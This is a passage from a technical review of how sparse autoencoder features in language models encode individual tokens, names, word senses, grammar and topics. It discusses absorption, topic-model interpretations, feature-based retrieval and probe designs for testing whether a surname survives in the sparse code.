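Which tokens get their own features depends on the size of the dictionary. Dooms and Wilhelm compared SAEs of different sizes on the same layer. The small ones had too few features to represent individual tokens, the medium ones had features that several tokens shared, and the large ones had features for specific tokens. Tokens that share a feature tend to be similar in meaning. A name therefore has to be common enough to get its own feature in a dictionary of a given size.

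### How many features belong to one token

The share of single-token features depends heavily on the definition. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined 3.9 million features from six models, including the RES-JB features. They found only 364 single-token features across all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, about 0.12% of the features in those layers, and 91% of the 364 were in the first layer. The paper reports 1.48% because it divides 364 by the number of features in one layer.

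Their definition was much stricter. They took the 20 tokens on which a feature was most active and required at least 60% of them to be the same complete word. They also required the second-highest activation to be at most 70% of the highest. This second rule probably excludes many features that Dooms and Wilhelm counted. If a feature is about equally active at every "told", its two highest activations will be close together and it will fail, even though it identifies the word. So the 0.12% is better read as a lower bound.

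For their deletion experiments, Cho and colleagues instead selected features by how clearly a feature's direction points towards one token's embedding. Of the 26,594 features in this analysis, 52% belonged to ordinary nouns, 8.4% to proper nouns, 4.6% to function words and only 0.7% (176 features across six models) to numbers. Some tokenizers have few number tokens, which may partly explain the low count.

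Deleting such a feature lowered the model's score for its token in 178 of the 208 layers tested. But in LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, the token returned to within a factor of two of its earlier rank 96% to 98% of the time. Other features there seem to carry enough information about the same word to compensate for the deleted one.

Features in newer models also commonly depend on particular tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that seemed related to reasoning, including some from Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. In 30% to 78% of these features, depending on the model, layer and texts, 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the feature's total activation. The features weren't a random sample, so the percentages don't apply to whole dictionaries, but they make it unlikely that the pattern is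 limited to GPT-2.

### A separate vector for each token

Dooms and Wilhelm regard most token features as uninteresting, because they reflect the statistics of the training text more than anything the model computes. Their remedy, the Tokenized SAE, adds a lookup table to the decoder:

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t).$$

Here $W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$ is a vector for the current token $t$. It starts as half the activation that $t$ produces alone, and training then adjusts it. The encoder stays the same, so the features only have to account for what the lookup vector doesn't.

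On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Tokenized SAEs reached the same reconstruction error with about 25% fewer active features. Across layers 5 to 11, they matched the final results of ordinary TopK SAEs with 6 to 10 times less training. Fewer than 5% of their features responded to any single token alone.

The gains carried over to Pythia 1.4B, a larger model. At layer 12, replacing the activations with an ordinary SAE's reconstructions raised prediction loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for the tokenized version. At layer 20, the figures were 15.5% and 12.1%. These SAEs were trained on 70 million tokens, which Dooms and Wilhelm say were too few.

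There is less evidence that the remaining features are more meaningful. Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features from each of five SAEs, without knowing which SAE each feature came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics). The TopK SAE averaged 1.7 and its tokenized version 3.0. They call these results preliminary. In the main comparison of reconstruction error, a human error prevented one tokenized variant, a standard ReLU SAE with a lookup table, from learning its table.

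The post also lists as drawbacks that 10% to 50% of the features in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 small were dead, meaning they almost never became active, and that the table tripled the size of the SAE. It then discusses the objection that a wide enough dictionary has room for token features. Its response is that most researchers still used about 25,000 features, but this doesn't answer the objection for larger dictionaries, such as the one with 16 million features that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4.

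Another drawback of the remedy is that someone who sees only the sparse code may be unable to recover the current word, which is normally the easiest to read. The decoder already receives the current token, so the code no longer has to record it. The freed features could represent earlier words instead, but nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

Many features seem to respond to patterns in the text, judging by those that Dooms and Wilhelm picked out as interesting. One responds to phrases such as "shown that" and "found that", another to a currency sign followed by a number, and another to full names of famous people, particularly politicians. At the end of "€412", the currency feature could indicate that the text gives an amount of money, but not how much.

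### Splitting and absorption

A word can also be spread over several features. One reason is splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using the first letters of tokens. In one SAE for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L".

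Researchers detect splitting by training a probe on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a second feature improves the score a lot, the property is probably split across several features. Splitting is not much of a problem for someone looking for the property, as long as they check all the features involved.

Absorption is harder to notice. In the fourth layer of the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. It was active on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short", where a feature specific to that token was active instead.

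The "short" feature supplied the missing information about the first letter. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction. When Chanin and colleagues switched the feature off, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". Switching off only the part of the feature that didn't point along the probe's direction had no significant effect.

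The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$, each of length one, and the activation at "short" contains both at strength 1. An SAE could use two features:

$$u + v = 1 \cdot u + 1 \cdot v, \qquad \text{penalty } 2\lambda.$$

It could also use one feature whose direction combines them:

$$u + v = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{u + v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{penalty } \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda.$$

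One combined feature reconstructs the activation as perfectly as two separate features, but with a lower sparsity penalty. In a TopK SAE, it frees one of the $k$ slots for active features. The encoder then has to keep the general feature inactive at "short", which it can do with a negative weight along $v$.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a small experiment with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE merged the general feature's direction into the specific feature and left the general feature inactive whenever the specific one was present. They also found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

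*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes absorption as expected whenever one property always implies another. Most words imply many properties, such as a first letter or a language. A general feature for surnames may therefore be inactive on a surname common enough to have its own feature, and would be more likely to activate on a rarer surname without one. Someone who looked only at the general feature could miss the common surnames, even though the sparse code identifies those best.

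Later work confirms that SAE design matters. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured absorption for all 26 letters and found that it grows as SAEs become wider and sparser. In some very sparse SAEs, with fewer than about 50 active features, the main letter features were active on only 9% to 70% of the tokens they should have covered. No other feature supplied the missing letter information, so these SAEs had failed to represent it.

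### Parts of speech

A token's features also reflect its grammar. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3 8B with an SAE of 131,072 features. They used texts from GUM, a collection of about 250,000 English tokens with grammatical labels. When the tokenizer split a word into pieces, they took the SAE features from the first piece.

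No part of speech had a single feature to itself. Bondielli and colleagues therefore ranked the features most useful for each part of speech and counted how many it took for 95% of its words to activate at least one. The table gives some of these counts, several calculated from percentages in the paper. The last column shows how well a classifier identified the part of speech from the combined set of features.

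| Part of speech | Features needed | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions such as "and" | 4 | 0.96 |
| Determiners such as "the" | 11 | 0.94 |
| Numerals | 12 | 0.90 |
| Prepositions | 16 | 0.91 |
| Nouns | 34 | 0.90 |
| Verbs | 52 | 0.90 |
| Proper nouns | 60 | 0.83 |
| Adjectives | 81 | 0.85 |

Across all 17 categories, a classifier using only 498 selected features labelled about 87% of words correctly, close to the 88% it reached with the full code. With the same number of randomly chosen features, accuracy fell to 24%. A probe on the original activations reached 92%, so the SAE had lost some grammatical information.

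The feature groups are far from exclusive. For instance, features for adjectives are often active on nouns. Bondielli and colleagues also point out that a group can be small simply because its category has few words. Four features could cover the conjunctions by responding separately to "and", "or" and "but", without representing conjunctions as a category.

In a control task that gave word forms random labels, the probe still labelled 54% of words correctly, compared with 88% for the real labels. The paper concludes that word identity plays a minor role. But the 54% shows that the code often identifies the word form, which is useful for recovering words. The probe may have recognised only very common words, since they make up a large share of any text.

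Some features are active on much broader classes of words. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. In early layers of Gemma 2 2B, many of them distinguished nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words. One feature was active mainly on proper nouns. Such a feature would show that "Okafor" belongs to a name, but would not distinguish it from "Petrov".

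### Word senses

Whether features distinguish the senses of a word is less clear. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with "space" in "outer space" and "the space between his teeth". For each pair, they checked whether the same feature was most active at the shared word in both sentences. Ideally, the most active feature would be the same when the word keeps its meaning and different when its meaning changes.

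A public SAE for GPT-2 small was right on 66% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Its strongest feature was the same for 94% of pairs with the same meaning, but also for 62% of pairs with different meanings, so the feature depended mostly on the word and only sometimes on its sense. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B was right on 52% of pairs. Its strongest feature was the same for 74% of pairs with the same meaning and 70% of pairs with different meanings, so it gave almost no information about the sense. An SAE for the small model Pythia 70M was right on 51% of pairs.

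When the features did differ, the differences sometimes fit the word's meaning in each sentence. For "space" in the astronaut sentence, the strongest feature promoted "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity" as output tokens. In the sentence about teeth, the strongest feature promoted "Layout" and "occupied".

Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small and found that lower reconstruction error didn't necessarily mean better separation of word senses. Features distinguished senses better from about layer 6 onwards, even though reconstruction error was higher there. Plain ReLU SAEs had a better F1 score than TopK SAEs, which were designed to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. Accuracy rose with dictionary size but levelled off at about 64 times the activation width.

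This test probably underestimates what the whole code contains, because it uses only the most active feature. If that feature identifies the word, less active ones could still identify its sense. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest comparing all the active features instead.

### Features for the next token

Some features concern the next token. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, close to the output, Sun and colleagues found 114 features that raise or lower the model's scores for next tokens starting with a particular character. They multiplied each feature's direction by the output matrix, which gives the feature's effect on every token's score. They kept a feature if at least 90 of the 100 tokens it raised most, or of the 100 it lowered most, began with the same character.

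Twenty-one of these features were dense, about a fifth of all the dense features in that layer. The one for "R" was active on 16% of tokens. Others were narrower, such as a feature for tokens starting with "br", which was active on 0.6%. Sun and colleagues think this is another case of splitting.

The letter features in layer 25 are easy to confuse with the ones that Chanin and colleagues studied. The "starts with S" feature is active when the current token starts with "s", whereas the layer 25 features affect which letter the next token is likely to start with. Suppose the text so far is "Maria Okafor paid 412 euros to a clinic in" and the model predicts "Lyon" next. A feature that promotes tokens starting with "L" might then be active at "in", although no word in the text starts with that letter. Someone who read the feature as a record of the text would wrongly conclude that a word starting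 with "L" had already appeared.

A feature's weights help to tell the two uses apart. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each feature's encoder weights with the embeddings of input tokens to see which tokens activate it, and its decoder direction with the output matrix to see which tokens it promotes. They then counted the features whose strongest matches formed a coherent set, such as variants of one word.

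In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the first layers matched coherent sets of input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the network. Features that promoted coherent sets of output tokens were nearly absent in the first layers and made up over half of the features in the last layer. The exact shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose, but the trends changed little when they varied the thresholds.

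In Gemma 2, both kinds of match were common in the early and late layers and rarer in the middle. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, so the two comparisons give similar results and can't easily show whether a feature concerns the current token or the next one.

Liu and Deng also tested 100 of the output-matching features in each of several layers by switching them off. In 88% to 100% of cases, this changed the score of the associated next token more than switching off another feature of matched size active at the same position. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features. Researchers often label a feature by the tokens it promotes. In the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, such a label mostly describes the model's next-token prediction.

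## How features represent topics and mixtures of words

A feature for the token "told" is active at that token and usually inactive at the next one. Other features respond to many words from one field. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a feature in a search model that was active on "prehistoric times", "archaeological park" and "ancient Egyptians". Such a feature could stay active through much of a passage on ancient history. Someone who sees that it is active can guess that a word like "tomb" or "ruins" occurs nearby, but can't tell which.

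When several of these features are active, the sparse code describes the text as a mixture of topics. Statisticians have long used topic models to describe documents this way, and Girrbach and Akata (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* that an SAE is a topic model.

### Documents as mixtures of topics

The best-known topic model is Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in 2003. It assumes that each document has a mixture of topics $\theta$, such as 60% medicine, 30% money and 10% travel. For every word, the model draws a topic from this mixture and then draws a word from that topic's list of probabilities. The medicine topic might give "clinic" a probability of 2% and "euros" almost none. The overall probability of word $i$ is therefore

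$$P(w_i) = \sum_k \theta_k\, \beta_{k,i},$$

where $\beta_{k,i}$ is its probability under topic $k$. Word order plays no part, so LDA treats a document as a bag of words.

Girrbach and Akata wrote a continuous version of this process. It produces a document embedding instead of a list of words. A document embedding is a single vector that a model computes for a whole text.

| Step | LDA | Continuous version |
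|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Draw the document's topic mixture | Draw the document's topic mixture |
| Length | Draw the number of words | Draw the number of contributions |
| Topic | Draw a topic for each word | Draw a topic for each contribution |
| Content | Draw a word from the topic's list | Draw a vector close to the topic's direction, and a strength |
| Result | Count the words | Add up the contributions and some noise |

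The result is a weighted sum of topic directions, which is also how an SAE's decoder rebuilds its input.

### From topics to the sparsity penalty

To get from this process to the SAE's loss, Girrbach and Akata make three assumptions:

- A document has a very large number of contributions, each so small that their total stays finite.
- All contributions from one topic point in exactly the same direction.
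- Given the mixture, the total strengths of different topics are independent.

Let $W$ be the matrix of topic directions and $s$ the total strength of all contributions. Topic $k$ then has strength $f_k = s\theta_k$, and the embedding is $x = Wf$ plus noise. The maximum a posteriori estimate is the values of $s$ and $\theta$ that are most probable given $x$ and the prior (the distribution assumed before seeing $x$). By Bayes' rule, the probability of $s$ and $\theta$ given $x$ is proportional to the probability of $x$ given $s$ and $\theta$, times their prior probability. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum.

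Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ contributes the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$. Under the assumptions, $s$ follows a gamma distribution with a shape parameter $\kappa$. Girrbach and Akata set $\kappa = 1$, which makes the prior on $s$ exponential, with some rate $r$, and they treat all mixtures as equally likely. The quantity to minimise is then

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x - Wf \rVert_2^2 + r s + \text{constant}.$$

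The mixture adds up to 1 and no strength is negative, so $s$ equals the sum of the feature strengths, $\lVert f \rVert_1$. Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives the SAE loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2 r$.

For TopK SAEs, computing the exact estimate would require searching through every possible set of active topics. Girrbach and Akata treat the encoder as an approximation to that search.

A weak step in the derivation replaces each topic's actual share of the total strength with its share in the mixture $\theta$. This is accurate when $\kappa$ is large, but the L1 penalty requires $\kappa = 1$, where the two shares can differ a lot. The same penalty also follows from a simpler assumption without topics, that each feature's strength is drawn independently from an exponential distribution. So the derivation shows that an SAE can be read as a topic model, but not that its features have to be topics.

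It also applies to embeddings of whole documents, which have no current token. Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are themes rather than single concepts useful for steering a model. Their conclusion fits document embeddings better than activations, where many features respond to single tokens.

### Where the word lists come from

The topics in the continuous model have directions but no words. Girrbach and Akata add the words after training. They freeze the SAE and fit a matrix $B$, in which $B_{k,i}$ is the probability of word $i$ under feature $k$. The probability of a word in a document is

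$$P(w_i) = \pi P_0(w_i) + (1 - \pi) \sum_k \theta_k B_{k,i},$$

where $\theta_k$ is now feature $k$'s share of the total strength in the document's sparse code. $P_0$ is the word's overall frequency and $\pi$ is 0.3, so the features don't have to account for words that are common everywhere. The sum has the same form as in LDA.

The matrix therefore records which words tend to occur in documents where a feature is active, not which words a particular embedding encodes. Names are unlikely to appear in the lists because Girrbach and Akata used only the 5,000 most frequent dictionary forms in each dataset. A rare surname like "Okafor" would drop out before fitting.

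They tested the word lists on five collections of text. They merged the 3,072 features of each SAE into 50 to 500 topics and took the 20 most probable words of each topic. A language model saw five of those words and one from another topic, and had to pick out the one that didn't belong. It was right 54% of the time with 50 topics and 40% with 500. With lists from the best of eight other topic models, it was right 45% and 32% of the time. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. The words in each list therefore belong together fairly well, but the test doesn't measure whether anyone could recover a document's wording from its code.

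### Pooling features over a text

Another way to describe a whole text is to compute a sparse code at every position and combine, or pool, the codes. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) counts the positions where each feature's strength is above the 80th percentile of its non-zero values. It then fits LDA and two other topic models to these counts instead of word counts, and calls the results Mechanistic Topic Models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) keeps each feature's maximum strength over all positions, or, for some purposes, only whether the feature was active at all.

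Suppose a feature for money has strengths 0, 3, 0 and 5 at four positions. The maximum is 5, the sum is 8, and the count is 2 if both non-zero strengths pass the threshold. None of these numbers shows where the feature was active or which other features were active at the same position. "Maria Okafor paid a clinic" and "A clinic paid Maria Okafor" would therefore have much the same pooled code, unless some features respond to a word's role. In terms of fillers and roles, pooling is close to giving every role the same vector.

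Pooling can also make words easier to recover, because it includes the activations at the words' own positions. Good results from a pooled code are therefore weak evidence about any single activation, such as the one at "Lyon".

The number of features available to describe a text also depends on whether pooling happens before or after the SAE. Girrbach and Akata used an embedding model that produces a single vector before the SAE is applied. In their largest text SAE, an average of 32 features described up to ten sentences and explained 78.5% of the variance. When pooling comes after the SAE, every token contributes its own set of active features.

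### What topics made of features capture

Zheng and colleagues used an SAE with about 16,000 features on Gemma 2 9B. Before fitting their topic models, they had a language model filter out features that seemed irrelevant to topics, such as low-level grammatical ones. This step removed many features that would help recover a text's wording.

They compared the models on eight datasets by asking GPT-4.1 which model's topics better described a document. They presented the topics in two formats, as lists of words or feature descriptions and as one-sentence summaries. A Mechanistic Topic Model came first in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and format, and 68 human judges largely agreed with GPT-4.1 on the two datasets they saw. The advantage was largest for short Reddit comments, poems and stories. For example, both versions of LDA found a religious topic in Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being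 Brought from Africa to America". The version with features also found topics on history and race, while the other topics found by the version with words were broad poetic themes.

On summaries of bills from the US Congress, however, all three word-based models did better when GPT-4.1 saw the lists. Zheng and colleagues think this was because the feature descriptions were less specific than the actual keywords. We would expect this if features preserve a text's topic better than its particular words, although the written descriptions may have caused some of the loss.

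Features and words led to similar topics in some collections. Over 70% of the feature topics for the bills and for Wikipedia articles had a correlation of at least 0.5 with a word topic across documents, but almost none did for Reddit comments and poems. Zheng and colleagues suggest that features also capture style, which lists of words tend to miss.

Jiang and colleagues found something similar with an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. They searched for texts in which a model was stuck in a repetitive loop. An ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the SAE features returned a text that kept repeating "de la peur et". When they grouped solutions to maths problems using only features related to reasoning, the groups reflected how the solutions were written, such as with "First" and "Then" or with "so" and "since". Ordinary embeddings grouped the same solutions by subject, such as money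 or time.

A pooled code therefore contains more than a bag of words, but it can still miss words. Jiang and colleagues warn that absorption makes features imperfect labels.

### Features as search terms

Search offers a more direct test of word content, because a search engine often has to match particular words. BM25, a standard word-matching score, rates a document $d$ for a query $q$ by

$$\sum_{t \in q} \log\frac{N - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5} \cdot \frac{c_t (k_1 + 1)}{c_t + k_1 K_d}.$$

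Here $N$ is the number of documents, $n_t$ is the number that contain term $t$, and $c_t$ is how often $t$ occurs in document $d$. The logarithm gives rare terms more weight. The second fraction makes each repetition of a term add less to the score than the one before, at a rate set by $k_1$, and $K_d$ corrects for the document's length.

Clavié and colleagues replaced the words with SAE features. They trained SAEs on the token activations of retrievers, which are models trained to give a query and a relevant document similar vectors. Each SAE had 32,768 features, 16 of them active per token. For each text, they summed each feature's strength over the tokens and, by default, used the square root of the sum as $c_t$.

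BM25 relies on some terms being much rarer than others. In natural language, the $r$-th most common word occurs roughly $1/r$ times as often as the most common one, a pattern called Zipf's law. The Nomic retriever's features roughly followed this pattern in a large collection of web passages, though a few were active in almost every passage and the frequencies of the rest fell less steeply than those of words.

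The table shows results on BEIR, a set of 15 search tasks, and on LIMIT, a task that is easy for word matching but very hard for retrievers that store each text as one vector. The BEIR score is an average between 0 and 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the results. The LIMIT score is the share of relevant documents that appear in the first 20 results.

| Method | BEIR | LIMIT |
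|---|---|---|
| BM25 with words | 0.419 | 0.949 |
| SPLADE-v3, which learns weights for words | 0.502 | 0.665 |
| Contriever, usual score | 0.415 | 0.027 |
| Contriever, BM25 with features | 0.474 | 0.510 |
| Nomic, usual score | 0.521 | – |
| Nomic, BM25 with features | 0.526 | – |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, usual score | 0.547 | 0.857 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, BM25 with features | 0.500 | 0.832 |
| BERT, BM25 with features | 0.245 | – |

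Contriever and Nomic normally compare one vector per text. Using features instead improved both, though only slightly for Nomic. On LIMIT, features raised Contriever's score about 19-fold, so its token activations must contain much of the word information that its single vector doesn't capture. But BM25 with the actual words still found nearly twice as many relevant documents, so the features were missing a good deal of the word information.

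GTE-ModernColBERT already keeps a vector for every token, and features lowered both of its scores in the table. But with features, its first 1,000 results on LIMIT contained 98% of the relevant documents, up from 88%.

All of these models are retrievers. BERT, which had no retrieval training, did far worse than the others, and Clavié and colleagues conclude that retrieval training produces the information that makes the method work. Llama and Gemma were trained to generate text instead, so the results may not carry over to them.

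Clavié and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro sort the features into three kinds. About a third responded to a particular word, about 10% to a narrow idea, such as the one shared by "buy" and "purchase", and the rest to broad topics. One of the word features was active on "Bridge" in both "Moore's Creek Bridge" and "Mount Hope Bridge", so other features would have to indicate which bridge is meant.

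### Adding an adjective

If a sparse code were a simple bag of properties, adding a property to a description would add features and leave the others active. For example, "yellow shovel" would activate the features for "shovel" and some for "yellow". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this idea.

They first checked whether sets of active features carry useful information about a text. Using Gemma 3 270M, they compared 30,000 short passages by how many features their tokens had in common. One group of similar passages was about political conferences and other meetings. In this group, the tokens with the most features in common were often the host organisation or the host city, such as New York, Brussels, Melbourne or Moncton. The shared features could therefore show that a city was hosting a meeting, but not which city.

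Bolik and colleagues then built artificial activations from known, independent features and trained SAEs on them. When they combined two features, the set of active SAE latents was close to the union of the sets for each feature alone, provided the SAE was wide enough. An SAE can therefore represent its input as a bag of properties if the input is structured that way.

For real models, they used 200 nouns in sentences such as "This is a shovel." and added up to five adjectives before each noun. They looked only at the features active at the noun itself and measured

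$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\lvert F(\text{shovel}) \setminus F(\text{yellow shovel}) \rvert}{\lvert F(\text{shovel}) \rvert},$$

where $F$ is the set of features active at "shovel" in each sentence, and the numerator counts those active only without the adjective. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's features switched off. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth. The main results are from Gemma 3 270M, but the trends were similar in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

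In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer. When these features disappeared, around 80% of them had a value near zero at the noun before the SAE applied its cut-off, and few had a strongly negative value. This looks more like gradual weakening than active suppression.

Absorption could explain some of the loss, if a feature for a more specific phrase replaced a general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which train several dictionary sizes at once and reduce absorption, showed trends similar to those of other SAEs. But the different types of SAE were trained on different language models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of SAE design. In a TopK SAE, some loss is unavoidable, since every new feature must displace another.

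This result rules out a simple union, but the word "shovel" may still be recoverable. The measure counts weak and strong features equally, so the features that identify the word could be among those that stay active. A probe on the whole code would test this better than checking single features, since many of the features for "shovel" switch off in "yellow shovel" even though the phrase still refers to a shovel.

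### Treating positions as independent

Topic features should stay active over many positions, but the SAE's training does nothing to encourage this. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, explain why, using the same Bayesian reading of the loss as Girrbach and Akata. The sparsity penalty is a sum of separate penalties, one for each position. A sum of negative logarithms corresponds to a product of probabilities, so the prior over the codes at $T$ positions is

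$$P(f_1, \dots, f_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(f_t).$$

The penalty uses the formula for independent codes, so one topic feature active at ten positions in a row incurs the same penalty as ten unrelated features of the same strength, each active at one position.

Activations are far from independent across positions. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations at the previous 500 positions could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Activations also became more complex as the text went on, whereas under the prior the number of active features has the same distribution at every position. They prove that an SAE with too few active features will switch between different sets of features even for very similar activations, so the features that represent a topic could change while the topic continues.

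In Gemma 2 2B, clusters of SAE codes from a story mostly contained occurrences of the same word, such as "and", from different parts of the story. The SAE codes were also more similar to the quickly changing part of the activations (about 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the slowly changing part (about 0.36).

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part it can predict from earlier activations and a sparse remainder. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow part of the activations, and its clusters followed the events of the story. The total reconstruction error was about the same as a BatchTopK SAE's. But the sparsity penalty applies only to the remainder, so the predictable part may be harder to read as a short list of topics.

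The independence prior makes slow features less likely but doesn't prevent them. The encoder often gives similar activations similar codes, and the score of 0.36 shows that SAE codes contain some of the slowly changing information. Even a method that captures this information well may not recover particular words, because a code could change with each event in a story without encoding the characters' names.

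## Testing what the sparse code keeps

A sparse code can indicate that a text concerns a medical payment without indicating who paid. A researcher can test for the payer's name by training the same kind of probe on four vectors from the same position: the activation $a$, the sparse code $f$, the reconstruction $\hat{a}$ and the reconstruction error $e = a - \hat{a}$. Comparing the four results shows roughly where information about the name was lost.

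### One word, four probes

Suppose half of the texts in a collection contain "Okafor" before the last token. The researcher records the four vectors at the last token and trains each probe on the same texts and labels. A probe's recall is the share of new texts containing "Okafor" in which it detects the name. A probe that flagged every text would have perfect recall, so the researcher sets each probe's threshold to give the same rate of false alarms, such as 1% of the texts without the name.

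A linear probe with weights $w$ gives the reconstruction the score

$$w \cdot \hat{a} = (W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} w) \cdot f + w \cdot b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The right-hand side is a linear score on the code, so a linear probe on the code can recover anything that a linear probe on the reconstruction can. If the probe on the code does worse, it was probably trained on too few texts for its many thousands of inputs.

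The score of a probe trained on the activation also splits exactly between the reconstruction and the error:

$$w \cdot a = w \cdot \hat{a} + w \cdot e.$$

Tiwari and colleagues calculated this split for their probe, which distinguishes true from false statements. The reconstruction supplied 26% of the probe's margin (how strongly its score favours one answer), and the error supplied the other 74%. Switching off the features most closely aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the original activation.

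These figures are for a probe with fixed weights. A new probe, trained on the reconstruction, might find the same information along other directions. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with probes that detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On new prompts of the kind used in training, probes trained on the reconstruction had an AUC 0.002 lower than probes trained on the activation. On unfamiliar kinds of prompts, the gap was 0.048. Many words in a prompt can reveal harmful intent, so the small gap on familiar prompts is weak evidence that the reconstruction keeps a single surname.

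The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of recall.

| Activation | Reconstruction | Code | Error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High or low | The SAE kept the word |
| High | Low | High | High or low | The active features identify the word, but their sum blurs it |
| High | Low | Low | High | The SAE lost the word |
| High | Low | Low | Low | The reconstruction and the error each hold part of the word's trace, or the probes had too little data |
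| Low | Low | High | High or low | The encoder's cut-off made the word easier to read |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | The word is absent, or present in a form that a linear probe can't read |

Words can be recovered from the reconstruction error with high recall even when the sparse code also keeps them. When the sparsity penalty reduces the activation of a name's feature, the error contains the part that was removed, so the name can be readable from both the code and the error.

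### What the error contains

Researchers sometimes call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter". In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied it in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others.

Their main result is that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Across SAEs, the share of variance explained ranged from 15% to 72% for the error vector and from 70% to 95% for its squared length.

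Missing word features would produce this kind of predictable error. Suppose an SAE has no features for certain words, whose directions $u_j$ have length one and are nearly perpendicular. The strength of word $j$ in the activation is then about $u_j \cdot a$, so the missing part is about

$$\sum_j (u_j \cdot a)\, u_j = \Big(\sum_j u_j u_j^{\top}\Big) a,$$

which is a fixed matrix times the activation. Engels and colleagues also place most of the features that an SAE has not yet learned in the linearly predictable part. In the middle layers, only this part shrank as SAEs grew, while the rest stayed about constant at a given sparsity. When they trained new SAEs on each part, the one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well and had less interpretable features.

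Larger SAEs reduce the error, but slowly. For SAEs with about 60 active features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the share of variance left unexplained by $W$ features was roughly

$$0.186 + 2.708\, W^{-0.317}.$$

This gives about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. If the trend continued, no dictionary would get below 18.6%, and about 12 percentage points of that would be the unpredictable part.

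The larger SAEs also reconstructed activations poorly in mostly the same contexts as the smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted the size of a large SAE's error at each token fairly well by multiplying a small SAE's error by a constant. So if an SAE reconstructs the activation at "Lyon" badly, a larger one probably will too, though perhaps less badly. They measured the size of the errors, not which words were missing, so names may not be the cause of the errors.

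These results also make the error probe a less specific test of what the code loses. If part of the error is a linear function of the whole activation, the error may contain traces of words that the code represents well. The gap in performance between the probe on the activation and the probe on the code is therefore a better measure of loss, and the error probe is mainly useful for explaining that gap.

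### Ruling out easier explanations

A sparse code with 131,072 entries gives a probe many ways to fit a few hundred training texts by chance. To check for this, the researcher can shuffle the labels so that they mark "Okafor" as present in random texts. Recall on new texts should then fall to the false-alarm rate. If it stays higher, the test texts probably overlap with the training texts.

Names also tend to be rarer than common nouns, so their probes have fewer examples to learn from. Each word should therefore have the same number of training texts, and each surname should be compared with an equally rare common noun. If the noun is just as hard to recover, the difficulty comes from rarity rather than from the word being a name.

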